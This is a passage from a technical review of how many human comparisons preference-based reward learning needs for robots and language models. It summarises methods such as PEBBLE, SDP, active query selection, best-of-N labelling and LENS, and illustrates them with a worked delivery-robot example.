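However, the agent in those recordings had trained on the true reward, which a project does not have at an early stage. A human beginner who practises could take the agent's place, but people improve less steadily than a training algorithm, and the experiment did not include human beginners. For example, if the operator tried D as a shortcut on the fourth day, the ranking by date would put D above B, and w would have to be negative.

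### Labelling bad behaviour in advance

Random behaviour is easy to collect at the start of a project and is usually bad. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use it to reduce the number of questions people have to answer. Their method, sub-optimal data pre-training (SDP), labels every step of the random behaviour with the lowest possible reward, which was zero in their tasks, and trains the reward model to predict that value before anyone makes a comparison.

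Next, SDP puts the same data in the agent's memory and lets the agent practise for a while. This changes the agent's behaviour, so the first clips that people judge include more than the random behaviour the model has already seen. Ordinary preference-based learning then begins. Each change to the reward model also updates the agent's stored rewards, so the false zeros need not last. Performance suffered when Muslimani and Taylor kept them fixed.

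They added SDP to four existing algorithms in nine simulated robot tasks, using 50,000 random steps and a computer that answered according to the true reward. For fairness, they also gave the random data to the algorithms without SDP. SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and never made either significantly worse. In a walking task with 100 comparisons, for example, it raised PEBBLE's return from 174 to 490. Each result is an average of only five training runs, and some of the 23 improvements look less certain than others. In one door-unlocking test, success rose from 26% to 36%, but the margins of error were 23 and 39 percentage points.

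Muslimani and Taylor also ran a study with 16 people, most of whom had a background in AI. Seven of them made 40 comparisons each for a task in which a pendulum must swing up and balance, and twelve made 48 each for a similar task with a pole on a cart. In each task, SDP significantly outperformed PEBBLE on at least one of the two measures. Both tasks are simple, and the researchers chose them because they need few comparisons.

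Unlike D-REX, SDP does not need a competent demonstrator, but it does need bad data. It failed when Muslimani and Taylor gave it data from a fully trained agent, because it taught the reward model that good behaviour was worthless. It also worked less well when they replaced the recorded states and actions with random numbers. Data from partly trained agents on a related task, such as standing instead of walking, did about as well as data from random behaviour on the task itself.

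SDP also relies on human comparisons for all the finer distinctions. If the delivery robot wandered at random, SDP would give its clean and muddy steps the same reward, and the model could learn the difference only from people's later answers.

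## How many comparisons does a robot or game-playing agent need?

Noise and random behaviour can supply labels with little human effort, but they cannot show how many clean steps a muddy square is worth. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people make such judgements while the agent trains. The agent acts under its current policy, and the learner records what happens. The learner then picks pairs of short segments of this record, a judge says which segment in each pair is better, and the learner fits the reward model to all the answers so far. The agent trains on that reward model for a while, which changes its behaviour, and the learner picks new pairs.

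T-REX works from a fixed set of recordings instead. If the set contains only B and C, the delivery robot drives D, as in the earlier example, and nothing corrects it. In the loop, the judge next compares D with C and prefers C. Fitting w to both this answer and the first one, B over C, gives about 3.6, and the robot drives A. The robot had to act on the wrong reward and drive D before the judge could reject that trip, so the loop can correct only mistakes that appear while the judge is still answering.

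### From thousands of comparisons to hundreds

Christiano and colleagues applied this loop to neural networks in 2017. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) report in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that this work used over 5,500 labels for each Atari game. Giving that many labels would take about five and a half hours at the speed Christiano and colleagues reported. Ibarz and colleagues later used 3,400 labels along with demonstrations.

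Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, set out to reduce the number further. (PEBBLE is also one of the algorithms that Muslimani and Taylor improved with random data.) They saw that the first questions are often wasted. An untrained agent moves at random, so its clips cover few situations and are hard to judge. PEBBLE therefore has the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a question. During this stage, the agent's reward for reaching a state s is

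r(s) = log ‖s − sₖ‖

where sₖ is the k-th nearest of the states the agent has already visited. The reward is high in places unlike any that the agent has seen, so the agent spreads out. The delivery robot would try unfamiliar streets, and the judge's first pair would be more likely to show a useful contrast.

PEBBLE also reuses old experience, so the agent learns more from each step it takes. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn only from the agent's latest behaviour, because these work better when the reward keeps changing. PEBBLE instead uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past steps and learns from them many times. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them after each update. This takes computing time but no human time.

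Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated running and walking tasks, with ten runs of each. A computer made the comparisons according to the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE's agents did as well as SAC agents trained directly on the true reward. They also rebuilt the 2017 method with the newer PPO algorithm. With up to 2,100 comparisons, it did not match PPO trained on the true reward.

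To find out which change mattered, they held the budget at 1,400 comparisons and added the changes one at a time on a walking task with a four-legged robot. Recalculating the stored rewards improved performance significantly. Adding exploration made learning faster and raised the final performance further. Exploration also helped the rebuilt 2017 method on two of the three tasks, so its benefit does not depend on the rest of PEBBLE. Judgements of longer clips improved the reward model more than judgements of single steps.

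With human judges, the counts were much lower. Fifty comparisons taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip, 50 taught a cart to swing a pole, and 200 taught the four-legged robot to wave a front leg. Another 200 taught a two-legged robot to walk on both legs, after the benchmark's own reward function gave the maximum score to an agent that walked on one. No task took more than an hour of human time. But the judges were Lee and colleagues, who knew how the system worked, and there was no score for measuring the new behaviours. I would treat 50 to 200 comparisons as enough for a skilled judge teaching a simple behaviour, not as a typical requirement.

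### Why greater accuracy is expensive

In the half-space argument, each correct answer could halve the set of possible rewards. Progress is slower when the judge sometimes errs. Suppose many judges, all with β = 1 and the same true costs, compare A and B. If w is 3, 73% of them will choose A, and if w is 2.6, 65% will. To tell these values apart, the learner must estimate the percentage accurately, as in an opinion poll, where halving the error takes four times as many answers. The standard error of the learner's estimate of w (its typical distance from the true value) is about 0.5 after 20 answers and 0.25 after 80.

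The same reasoning applies to a reward that is a weighted sum of k known features. With n comparisons that vary all the features, the typical error in the weights is proportional to

√(k / n)

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao established a rate for linear rewards under which halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes twice as many for the same accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *LEASE* that this analysis covers only the linear case.

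A judge who never erred would choose A over B every time, and the learner could conclude only that w is more than 2, however often it asked. If the judge sometimes errs, the learner can use how often that happens to estimate how close the two routes are. This matters because most research on robots replaces people with a computer that answers from the true reward. Zhu and colleagues attribute this practice to cost, and cite arguments that such perfectly consistent answers can make the true preferences harder to learn. Real judges also make errors that the Bradley-Terry model does not predict, which a later section covers.

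The formula is a poor guide to neural networks if k is the number of weights. Even a small network with two layers of 64 units has more than 4,000 weights, but in one set of experiments described below, 68 comparisons were enough for such networks to learn something useful. Many combinations of weights probably have little effect on which segment the network scores higher, so the comparisons have to determine far fewer combinations than there are weights.

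### Choosing which pairs to show

Some questions give the learner more information than others. For the delivery robot, one answer gives p(1 − p)m² of information about w, where p is the probability that the judge picks the better route and m is the difference in muddy squares. The standard error of w is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. The table shows the six pairs, with w = 3 and β = 1.

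| Pair | Difference in return | Chance of picking the better route | Difference in muddy squares | Information about w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 73% | 1 | 0.20 |
| A and C | 3 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| A and D | 4 | 98% | 2 | 0.07 |
| B and C | 2 | 88% | 1 | 0.10 |
| B and D | 3 | 95% | 1 | 0.05 |
| C and D | 1 | 73% | 2 | 0.79 |

A and C differ only in length, so we learn nothing about mud by comparing them. We learn little from comparing B and D because the judge will almost certainly pick B. C and D are the best pair to ask about because their returns are close but they differ by two muddy squares. Five answers about C and D reduce the standard error to about 0.5, while it would take about 20 answers about randomly chosen pairs to do the same.

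The learner cannot draw up this table in advance because it depends on w, so the cold-start problem arises again. If the current estimate were 1, A and D would seem equally good and therefore the most informative pair to compare, although at the true value they are among the least informative. The judge would probably choose A, the estimate would rise, and the learner's next choice of pair would be better.

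Researchers use three main rules to choose pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on the same answers and chose the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Suppose one model has w = 2.5 and another has w = 3.5. The first gives C a 50% chance of beating D, and the second gives it an 88% chance. For A beating B, the chances are 62% and 82%. The predictions differ more for C and D, so the learner would ask about that pair.

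PEBBLE's default rule instead uses entropy, choosing pairs for which the predicted chance of each answer is closest to 50%. This can waste questions on pairs whose answers give no information about w. For example, if the robot drives route A twice, every reward model predicts a 50% chance for each recording, so the pair has the highest possible entropy.

The third rule, information gain, avoids this problem:

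information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

H is the entropy, in bits. The first term measures how uncertain the answer is overall, and the second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew which model was right. Two recordings of the same route score zero. With the two models above, the pair C and D scores 0.13 bits, and the pair A and B scores 0.03. Their entropies are almost the same, at 0.89 and 0.86, so the entropy rule would barely distinguish between the pairs.

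### Do chosen questions beat random ones?

In the delivery example, choosing the best pair reduces the number of questions by three quarters. Experiments show smaller and less reliable benefits. Lee and colleagues found that disagreement and entropy both beat random choice for the four-legged robot, but neither helped on the two simpler tasks.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, ran a broader test. Calculating information gain requires a sample of plausible reward models, which takes a lot of computation to obtain for a neural network. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network on eight labelled pairs and records how its weights move during training. It then finds the 200 main directions and lets the weights vary only along those. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking something through noisy measurements,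 keeps a best estimate of the position along each direction and a measure of its uncertainty. It updates both after every answer without going back over the earlier ones. The learner can then use these estimates to draw 100 plausible networks and calculate the information gain of each pair.

Zhou and Biyik compared this with four other ways to represent uncertainty on 12 tasks, in which simulated robots run, a robot hand twirls a pen, or a point moves through a maze. After the eight initial labels, each method could use 60 questions, selected from 150,000 pairs of 50-step segments. A computer answered them, with errors on roughly 5% to 15% of the pairs. Zhou and Biyik measured how well each reward model predicted the answers for 3,000 other pairs, and scored the whole learning curve, so methods that learned early scored higher. The table shows how much the score rose when questions were selected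 by information gain instead of at random. The p-value is the probability of a rise at least that large if the selection method made no difference.

| Method | How it represents uncertainty | Gain over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace | A bell curve around the best-fitting weights | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | Many samples of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
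| PreferenceEKF | A bell curve over 200 directions | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | One network with random parts switched off | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing the questions helped significantly with three of the five methods, but not with PreferenceEKF. The representation of the reward model mattered at least as much. With chosen questions, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 above the ensemble, and choosing contributed only 0.01 of its score. Even with random questions, it would have scored about 0.04 above the ensemble with chosen ones. It also did better than the others when Zhou and Biyik withheld the eight initial labels, a test in which it used random directions instead of directions learned from training.

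The rule for selecting questions also mattered. PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling, the two strongest methods, did no better with questions selected by disagreement or entropy than with random ones.

Zhou and Biyik also tried labels from crowd workers in an earlier project. With these labels, no method did better with chosen questions than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a method designed for a single judge cannot represent. Another possible reason is that information gain uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict which answers will be useful. The simulated judge followed that model exactly, but people who depart from it could make those predictions wrong. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but it is a reason not to rely on active selection when several people share the labelling.

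Better predictions did not clearly lead to better behaviour either. Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train agents on stored recordings. The agents performed similarly under all five methods, matching or falling slightly below agents trained on the true reward. Training on stored recordings usually keeps an agent close to the recorded behaviour, so it may have hidden differences between the rewards. For an early project with one judge, information gain seems worth trying if it takes little compute, but I would not plan for fewer labels on the assumption that it will work.

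### Getting more out of the same answers

A network trained on only a few dozen answers can fit all of them and still be wrong about everything else, as the delivery robot's reward was after a single comparison of B and C. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) limits this by adding a bounded margin to the reward model's training, so that no single answer can change the reward too much. In the delivery example, a bound would stop w from falling indefinitely, but its final value would depend on the bound as well as on the judge.

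STAR also changes how the agent trains. An agent learns to predict the future return of each action, and it tends to choose actions whose return it overestimates. STAR counters this with a cautious estimate based on actions that are well represented in the agent's memory. Bai and colleagues report that STAR performed 34.8% better than the best existing methods when the agent could keep practising, and 29.7% better when it learned from stored data. These percentages measure performance and do not mean that a project would need a third fewer labels.

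Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many rules for choosing comparisons fail because they select old behaviour that the agent has since abandoned. Their method, PoLiCER, gives priority to segments that the current policy is likely to produce. Using only current behaviour can cause the reward model to overfit to the early answers, and the agent can then overestimate its future return. PoLiCER therefore resets the reward model and the agent's predictions of return at selected moments. Heo and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed existing methods in a range of walking and manipulation tasks.

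PoLiCER's rule would work poorly for the delivery robot, because the most informative pair is C and D, and a robot that has learned to drive A no longer produces either. Comparing abandoned routes is still useful there because the delivery reward has a single unknown weight, so the answer applies equally to the current route. A neural network, however, may score new situations inaccurately even after it has learned to score the old ones, and in that case questions about current behaviour are more useful.

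The agent can also look for behaviour that is worth asking about. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, train several copies of the reward model, several copies of a model that predicts the next state, and several that predict long-term return. The agent imagines sequences of H actions and scores each one by

Σ γᵗ(r + λᵣσᵣ + λ_dσ_d) + γᴴ(q + λ_qσ_q)

where the sum runs over the imagined steps. Here r is the predicted reward, q is the predicted return after the last step, and each σ is the uncertainty of one kind of prediction, for the reward (r), the next state (d) and the long-term return (q). The λ values, which the method adjusts during training, set how strongly uncertainty attracts the agent. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again. When choosing questions, UBP2 favours pairs that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty about it. Once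 the budget runs out, the agent stops planning and follows an ordinary policy.

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or hammering a nail, with a computer as the judge. Averaged over the whole of training, UBP2's success rate was 76.1%, compared with 60.8% and 61.6% for two existing methods and 62.6% for a version of UBP2 that did not seek out uncertainty. These averages reflect early success as well as final performance. Nabail and colleagues tuned the planning horizon separately for each task, which a new project might not be able to do.

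Removing only UBP2's rule for choosing questions lowered average success to 69.3%, and removing only its attraction to uncertain movements lowered it to 69.8%. Removing only its attraction to uncertain rewards left average success almost unchanged at 75.5%. Exploration helped mainly by teaching the agent how the world works, which needs no labels. On the harder tasks, UBP2's rule also did better than choosing questions by disagreement or entropy. With entropy, success at opening a door averaged 0.1%.

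Liu and colleagues note that real projects may have fewer than a hundred answers, and they add to a small set in a different way. Their method, LEASE, generates new pairs of trajectories with a learned model of the environment and labels them with the reward model. It keeps only the pairs for which several reward models give confident and similar predictions. If the delivery robot's estimate of w were 1, it would correctly prefer B to C with 98% confidence and wrongly prefer B to A with 73% confidence, so a strict threshold would keep the first label and reject the second. But a wrong label still passes the filter if all the models predict it confidently. Liu and colleagues report performance comparable to existing methods with fewer human comparisons. A project that already has data from similar tasks may reduce the number of comparisons far more, by a factor of up to about twenty, as a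 later section explains.

### Counting minutes instead of comparisons

Using fewer labels saves little time if each one takes long to give. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, timed several kinds of feedback in a car-racing game. They trained a simulator on 600 recorded drives, and one person then drove in it for about five minutes to produce material for labelling. The labeller either marked single moments as good, neutral or unsafe, compared two short clips, or compared two clips and also said whether each was safe. The table shows how much feedback the best agent trained on each kind needed.

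| Feedback | Seconds per answer | Answers | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks for single moments | 1.66 | 2,205 | 61 |
| Comparisons | 7.09 | 500 | 59 |
| Comparisons with safety judgements | 7.88 | 500 | 66 |

Comparisons required less than a quarter as many answers as marks but took about the same number of minutes. After the first 20 minutes, they led to considerably better driving than marks for the same amount of the labeller's time. Adding safety judgements took less than a second more per answer, and the resulting agent spent significantly less time on the grass, though it also drove more cautiously and covered less track. These results come from one main labeller and ten test drives per agent. A second labeller's average times were similar, at 6.4 to 8.1 seconds per answer.

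Kazantzidis and colleagues also measured how long the labeller had to wait. An earlier method, ReQueST, generates clips meant to be especially informative, and each 50-step clip took over three minutes to generate. Its best agent needed 75 clips and 3,675 marks, so the labeller spent 102 minutes marking them and about four hours waiting. The clips from five minutes of human driving were more varied, and agents trained on them scored somewhat better, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

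The judge can also spend longer waiting than answering when the computer only selects from existing clips. At about 7 seconds each, the 68 answers in Zhou and Biyik's experiments would take a person 8 minutes. The computing took 12 minutes on average with PreferenceEKF and 13 hours with last-layer sampling, because last-layer sampling goes back over all the earlier answers after each new one. If the learner instead chooses pairs at random from existing recordings, it can prepare all the questions in advance, and the judge can answer them in one sitting.

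## How many comparisons does a language model need?

Simulated robots learned simple tricks from 50 to 200 human comparisons, and Atari agents needed a few thousand. The language model experiments below use between 100 and 200,000 comparisons. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the finished answer. The judge compares two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores each whole answer.

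A language model's reward model starts from a network that has already learned from a vast amount of text, whereas a robot's starts from random weights. The designer replaces the network's final layer, which predicts the next token, with a small new part called a head. The head turns the network's embedding of the prompt and answer, a list of often several thousand numbers, into a single score. Since the network can already process text, it only has to learn from the comparisons which differences between answers matter to people. If the head is linear, the reward is a weighted sum of features, as it was with steps and muddy squares, but there may be thousands of features instead of two.

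The order of work also differs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard methods in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as preference-based training of language models is usually called, treat the comparisons as a fixed set. A project collects all its labels, then fits the reward model, then uses it to train the language model. If training leads to a new kind of bad answer, no judge sees it in time to reject it. The delivery robot had the same problem when its only comparison was B over C and it went on to drive D.

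### Learning while the labels arrive

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) instead updates both the reward model and the language model continually. The language model starts as a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that has been trained to follow instructions but has not gone through RLHF. The learner collects one comparison for each of 64 prompts, adjusts the reward model and then the language model, and moves on to the next 64 prompts with answers from the updated language model.

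To adjust the language model, the learner takes two answers to a prompt, Y and Y′, and computes a signal for Y:

signal = P(Y preferred to Y′) − 1/2 + ε

P is the reward model's prediction. A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one less likely. The learner uses each pair in both orders. If P is 0.7 and ε is zero, the better answer gets +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they get +0.25 and −0.15.

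Asghari and colleagues call ε an affirmative nudge. In their experiments, the language model improved for a while without it and then collapsed. Learning more slowly or going back to an earlier version avoided the collapse but worked less well than the nudge. They do not derive this effect. One possible reason for the collapse is that making an answer less likely doesn't determine which text becomes more likely instead, so repeated negative signals could push the model towards text that nobody has judged. Another term in the update keeps the model close to a moving average of its recent versions.

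The learner also chooses which answers to compare. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, all with the same embedding as input. Each combines a fixed random network with a trained one, so the 100 predictions can differ where labels are scarce. Together they increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. The learner requests a label for the pair whose 100 predicted probabilities vary most, much as Christiano and colleagues did with robots.

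One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." The entropy rule could have wasted a question on the first pair, as it could on two recordings of the same route. The variance rule avoids that pair because all the networks make nearly the same prediction about it.

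### How much of the tenfold saving would carry over?

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new method matched standard RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues compared them by win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's, across 1,000 prompts they had not used in training. At one minute per label, the new method would cut labeling time from about 3,300 hours to about 330.

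All of these labels came from a simulated judge rather than from people. The judge was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, which Google DeepMind had trained on real human feedback. The Bradley-Terry formula converted its scores for two answers into a probability, which was used to draw the preferred answer at random. Asghari and colleagues chose a judge more complex than the model in training so that the results would be more likely to carry over to people. But the simulated judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and its preferences never change. When Zhou and Biyik replaced such a judge with crowd workers in robot tasks, choosing which questions to ask no longer helped.

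The same simulated judge also computed the win rates. It scored both methods, so the comparison between them is fair, but a model can raise its win rate by learning this judge's quirks as well as by writing answers that people would prefer. A separate panel of human judges could have distinguished these two causes.

The tenfold saving also comes from several changes combined. Asghari and colleagues tested two intermediate methods, one that retrained both models from scratch after every 25,600 labels and one that updated them continually but compared randomly chosen answers. Both did much better than standard RLHF, and choosing which answers to compare improved the results further. A project that adopted only the selection rule should therefore expect less than a tenfold saving. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration reported twofold to fivefold savings.

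The method needs more computing than ordinary comparisons because it generates about 32 answers per label instead of two. It uses 16 to choose each question and another 16 for extra training on a new prompt. Reaching 20,000 labels takes about 310 rounds, and the judges have to finish each round before the next can begin.

Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels. They fitted the win rate of each method after n labels with the curve

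w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where a is the number of labels at which the trained model draws level with the original one, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. A larger b for the new method makes its advantage grow with n. At a million labels, its curve reaches a win rate that the curve for standard RLHF reaches only at a billion. That is 5,000 times as many labels as the 200,000 in the main comparison, so the projection depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the data. I would treat the tenfold saving as a result for this judge and the thousandfold saving as a conjecture.

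### Clear differences or near ties?

Melikidze and colleagues kept the data set separate from the training of the language model and studied only which pairs to label. For each prompt, 30 language models of different sizes and families each write an answer. An ensemble reward model estimates the quality of each answer and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule then picks two answers for a judge to compare. The judge, also a large language model, rates each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities and chooses the one with the higher average.

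They then used the finished data sets to train a new reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. They also used the data sets to train a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They averaged the language model's scores on four benchmarks. The table shows the gains over the starting model with about 60,000 prompts.

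| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain of the DPO model | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax: greatest uncertainty about who wins | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS: two answers that may each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB: a reliably strong answer and its closest rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS: one answer that may be the best, one that may be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
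| DeltaUCB: the largest gap that is still plausible | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen: a large and a small model, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise. Their own rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, look for pairs with a large difference in quality, and both clearly beat random choice in both columns. The three existing rules based on uncertainty did worse than random choice for DPO, and two of them also did worse for the reward model. DTS and MaxMinLCB often compared two strong answers, which gave the learner little contrast.

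In the headline result from Melikidze and colleagues, 5,000 to 10,000 labels on pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better DPO model than 60,000 labels on random pairs. The reward model, however, needed about 40,000 labels, only a third fewer than the full set, to match training on the full set without active selection. Random pairs were also a strong alternative for the reward model, which the researchers take as a sign that variety matters more for it than large gaps do.

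DeltaQwen needs no labels. It assumes that a model with 32 billion parameters gives a better answer than one from the same family with 0.6 billion, much as D-REX assumes that a noisier run is worse. DeltaQwen produced the best DPO model in the table, mostly because of its score on one benchmark, but the weakest reward model. It may still suit a project with no judge, if the larger model is better at the task.

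*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* recommends nearly the opposite of large gaps. In it, Zhao and Jun (2026) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the learner must put every pair in a given pool in the right order. Pairs with close returns are then the hardest, so their method spends most of its labels on them. The main term in their guarantee is proportional to

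ρ = min over plans of max over pairs of [V(pair) / gap(pair)²]

A plan sets the share of labels for each pair. V is the variance per label of the estimated difference in return under that plan, and the gap is the true difference. The best plan makes the hardest pair as easy as possible. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each testing a separate feature, with a gap of 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. A plan that labels all the pairs equally often needs labels in proportion to 100/0.1² = 10,000. Zhao and Jun's simpler method, which stops asking about a pair once its order is clear, needs them in proportion to 100 + 1/0.1² = 200. Both figures omit constants and logarithms.

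They also prove that no method can improve on the main term by more than a constant factor, which depends on how one-sided the easiest pair is. But the guarantee has other terms, and for their simulated test, with 100 pairs and 15 features, the formula requires more than six million labels for the initial estimate alone at 95% confidence. The practical version they ran used 75 for that step. Like Abbeel and Ng's formula for demonstrations, the guarantee is more useful for comparing strategies than for deciding how many labels to collect.

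The simpler method picks the pair with the largest value of

uncertainty about the gap − size of the estimated gap

Zhao and Jun tested it on human comparisons from Anthropic's data set of helpful and harmless answers. A frozen language model supplied the features, and the labels arrived 50 at a time. Over 50 runs, reward models trained with it predicted held-out judgements more accurately than those trained with five other rules, including random choice. They also did better at picking the best of eight new answers, though some of the differences could have been due to chance.

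The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. A near tie is informative only if the two items differ in something the learner still has to weigh, as routes C and D did. Two answers with the same meaning also tie, but the learner gains nothing from comparing them. Among answers from 30 models of very different ability, a large predicted gap suggests that two answers really differ. The goals also differ. Zhao and Jun require the right order even for close pairs, while a DPO model may learn more from clear examples of good and bad answers. For a new reward model, I would start with random pairs from varied sources and add a selection rule only if a test on held-out human labels shows it helps.

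### Asking for the best of several answers

A project can also use best-of-N labelling, in which a judge picks the best of N answers to a prompt and the learner records that this answer beats one of the others, chosen at random. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows how the choice of N affects what the reward model learns.

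For a simplified version in which the rejected answer is an independent draw, they show that the learned difference in reward between answers y and y′ is

N × log(F(y) / F(y′)) + a term that stays bounded as N grows

where F is the share of the model's answers that are no better than the given one. Take an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median. Each extra candidate widens the learned gap between them by about log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, and a wider gap can survive a larger estimation error. Between the 90th and 80th percentiles, each extra candidate adds only 0.12.

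The drawback of a large N is that nearly every comparison involves a top answer, so the learner gets few comparisons between middling ones. If a judge picks the best of the four delivery routes, the winner is always A. The learner never gets a comparison between B and C, so it can't set an upper limit on w, as with a perfect demonstration.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N, the number of answers per label, when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. They tested this on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts, with an existing reward model as the judge. With N = 16, 2,048 labels gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary comparisons (N = 2). This required a quarter as many labels, but the language model had to write twice as many answers, 32,768 instead of 16,384. In a synthetic test with at least 8,192 labels, ordinary comparisons matched or beat a larger N,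 but on the real prompts they only matched it.

Whether this saves human time depends on how quickly a person can find the best of 16 answers. Pukdee and colleagues suggest a knockout tournament, which would take 15 comparisons: 8, 4, 2 and 1 over four rounds. They give the number of comparisons as log₂ N, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, 2,048 labels would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the ordinary method. Even a judge who read each answer only once would have to read twice as many answers. The approach makes most sense for something like images, where people can pick a favourite at a glance. A project that runs a knockout could train on all 15 results instead of keeping only one.

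The mix of answers also matters. On a safety data set, Pukdee and colleagues found that including more low-scoring answers improved reward models, while including more high-scoring answers made them considerably worse. Answers from a weak early model may therefore help teach a reward model to recognise harmful answers.

### Making new comparisons from old ones

The last method needs no more comparisons from the judge. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) creates artificial comparisons directly in the embedding space, without writing any text. Its method, LENS, trains a small network called a variational autoencoder to compress each answer's embedding from 4,096 numbers to 16 and then rebuild the original. Adding a little random noise to the 16 numbers before rebuilding gives the embedding of a slightly different, imaginary answer. LENS assumes that variants of the preferred answer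 are still better than variants of the rejected one. An extra training term pushes the two groups apart, and LENS keeps only the most plausible variants.

Tao and colleagues started with 1,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's data set. To test each reward model, they had it pick the best of 16 answers to new prompts and scored its picks with a separate, well-trained reward model. The score rose from 1.43 without artificial data to 1.86 when LENS doubled the data set and 2.20 when it made the data set eight times as large. For comparison, they also had a language model write new answers and a reward model label them. This method reached at most 1.93 at eight times the size, even though the reward model that labeled the answers had learned from more than 100,000 comparisons. LENS therefore did better with far less outside data. It also generated its data in 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours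 for the other method.

The artificial comparisons contain no new judgements. They apply each existing label to similar answers, which helps if people would judge those answers in the same way. If a label is wrong, its variants repeat the mistake. The benefit also depends on the settings. Adding noise to the embeddings without the compression step gave no consistent benefit, and putting too much weight on keeping the compressed numbers close to a standard bell curve lowered the score to 1.23, below the result with no artificial data. A project with few labels would have little data to tune these settings.

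### Do the savings reach small projects?

Tao and colleagues also tested LENS with only 100 comparisons, and that test is the best evidence here for a project with hundreds of labels. Using LENS to make the data set four times as large raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, still well below the 1.43 achieved with 1,000 real comparisons. If the score rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in labels, 0.93 corresponds to about 215 real comparisons, so LENS helped roughly as much as doubling the labels. The scores came from another reward model, so we don't know how much of this improvement people would notice.

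The other measured savings begin at thousands of labels: 2,048 for best-of-N, 5,000 for selecting DPO pairs, and just under 20,000 for continual updating. Zhao and Jun collected human labels in small batches and found higher accuracy for the same number of labels, but did not report how many labels this saved.

On Asghari and colleagues' fitted curves, the saving shrinks as the number of labels falls. If we extrapolate down from a saving of about tenfold at just under 20,000 labels and 1,000-fold at a million, it disappears somewhere between 1,000 and 3,000 labels. They did not fit the curves for that purpose, so this is not a forecast, but it gives a project with 500 labels no reason to expect a tenfold saving. None of these methods has a measured saving with only tens of labels, where nearly all of the reward model's information has to come from a pretrained network.

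## What can earlier tasks, pretrained models and a few demonstrations save?

A few dozen answers can determine a reward only if something else has already ruled out most of the candidates. Suppose the designer has run delivery robots in several other towns, where the mud penalty was usually between 2.5 and 3.5 steps. In a new town, the learner can start with a belief, called a prior, in the form of a bell curve centred on w = 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. This prior provides about as much information as 20 answers about routes A and B.

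If the new town is different, the robot needs more answers with the prior than without it. Suppose the robots there have sealed motors, so a muddy square counts as 1 step and B is the best route. The judge prefers B to A 73% of the time, but the prior pulls the estimate towards 3 steps. On average, it takes about 17 answers to bring the estimate below 2, where the robot switches to B. A learner with no prior could follow the majority of the answers, which is right 88% of the time after five answers.

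### Comparisons from earlier tasks

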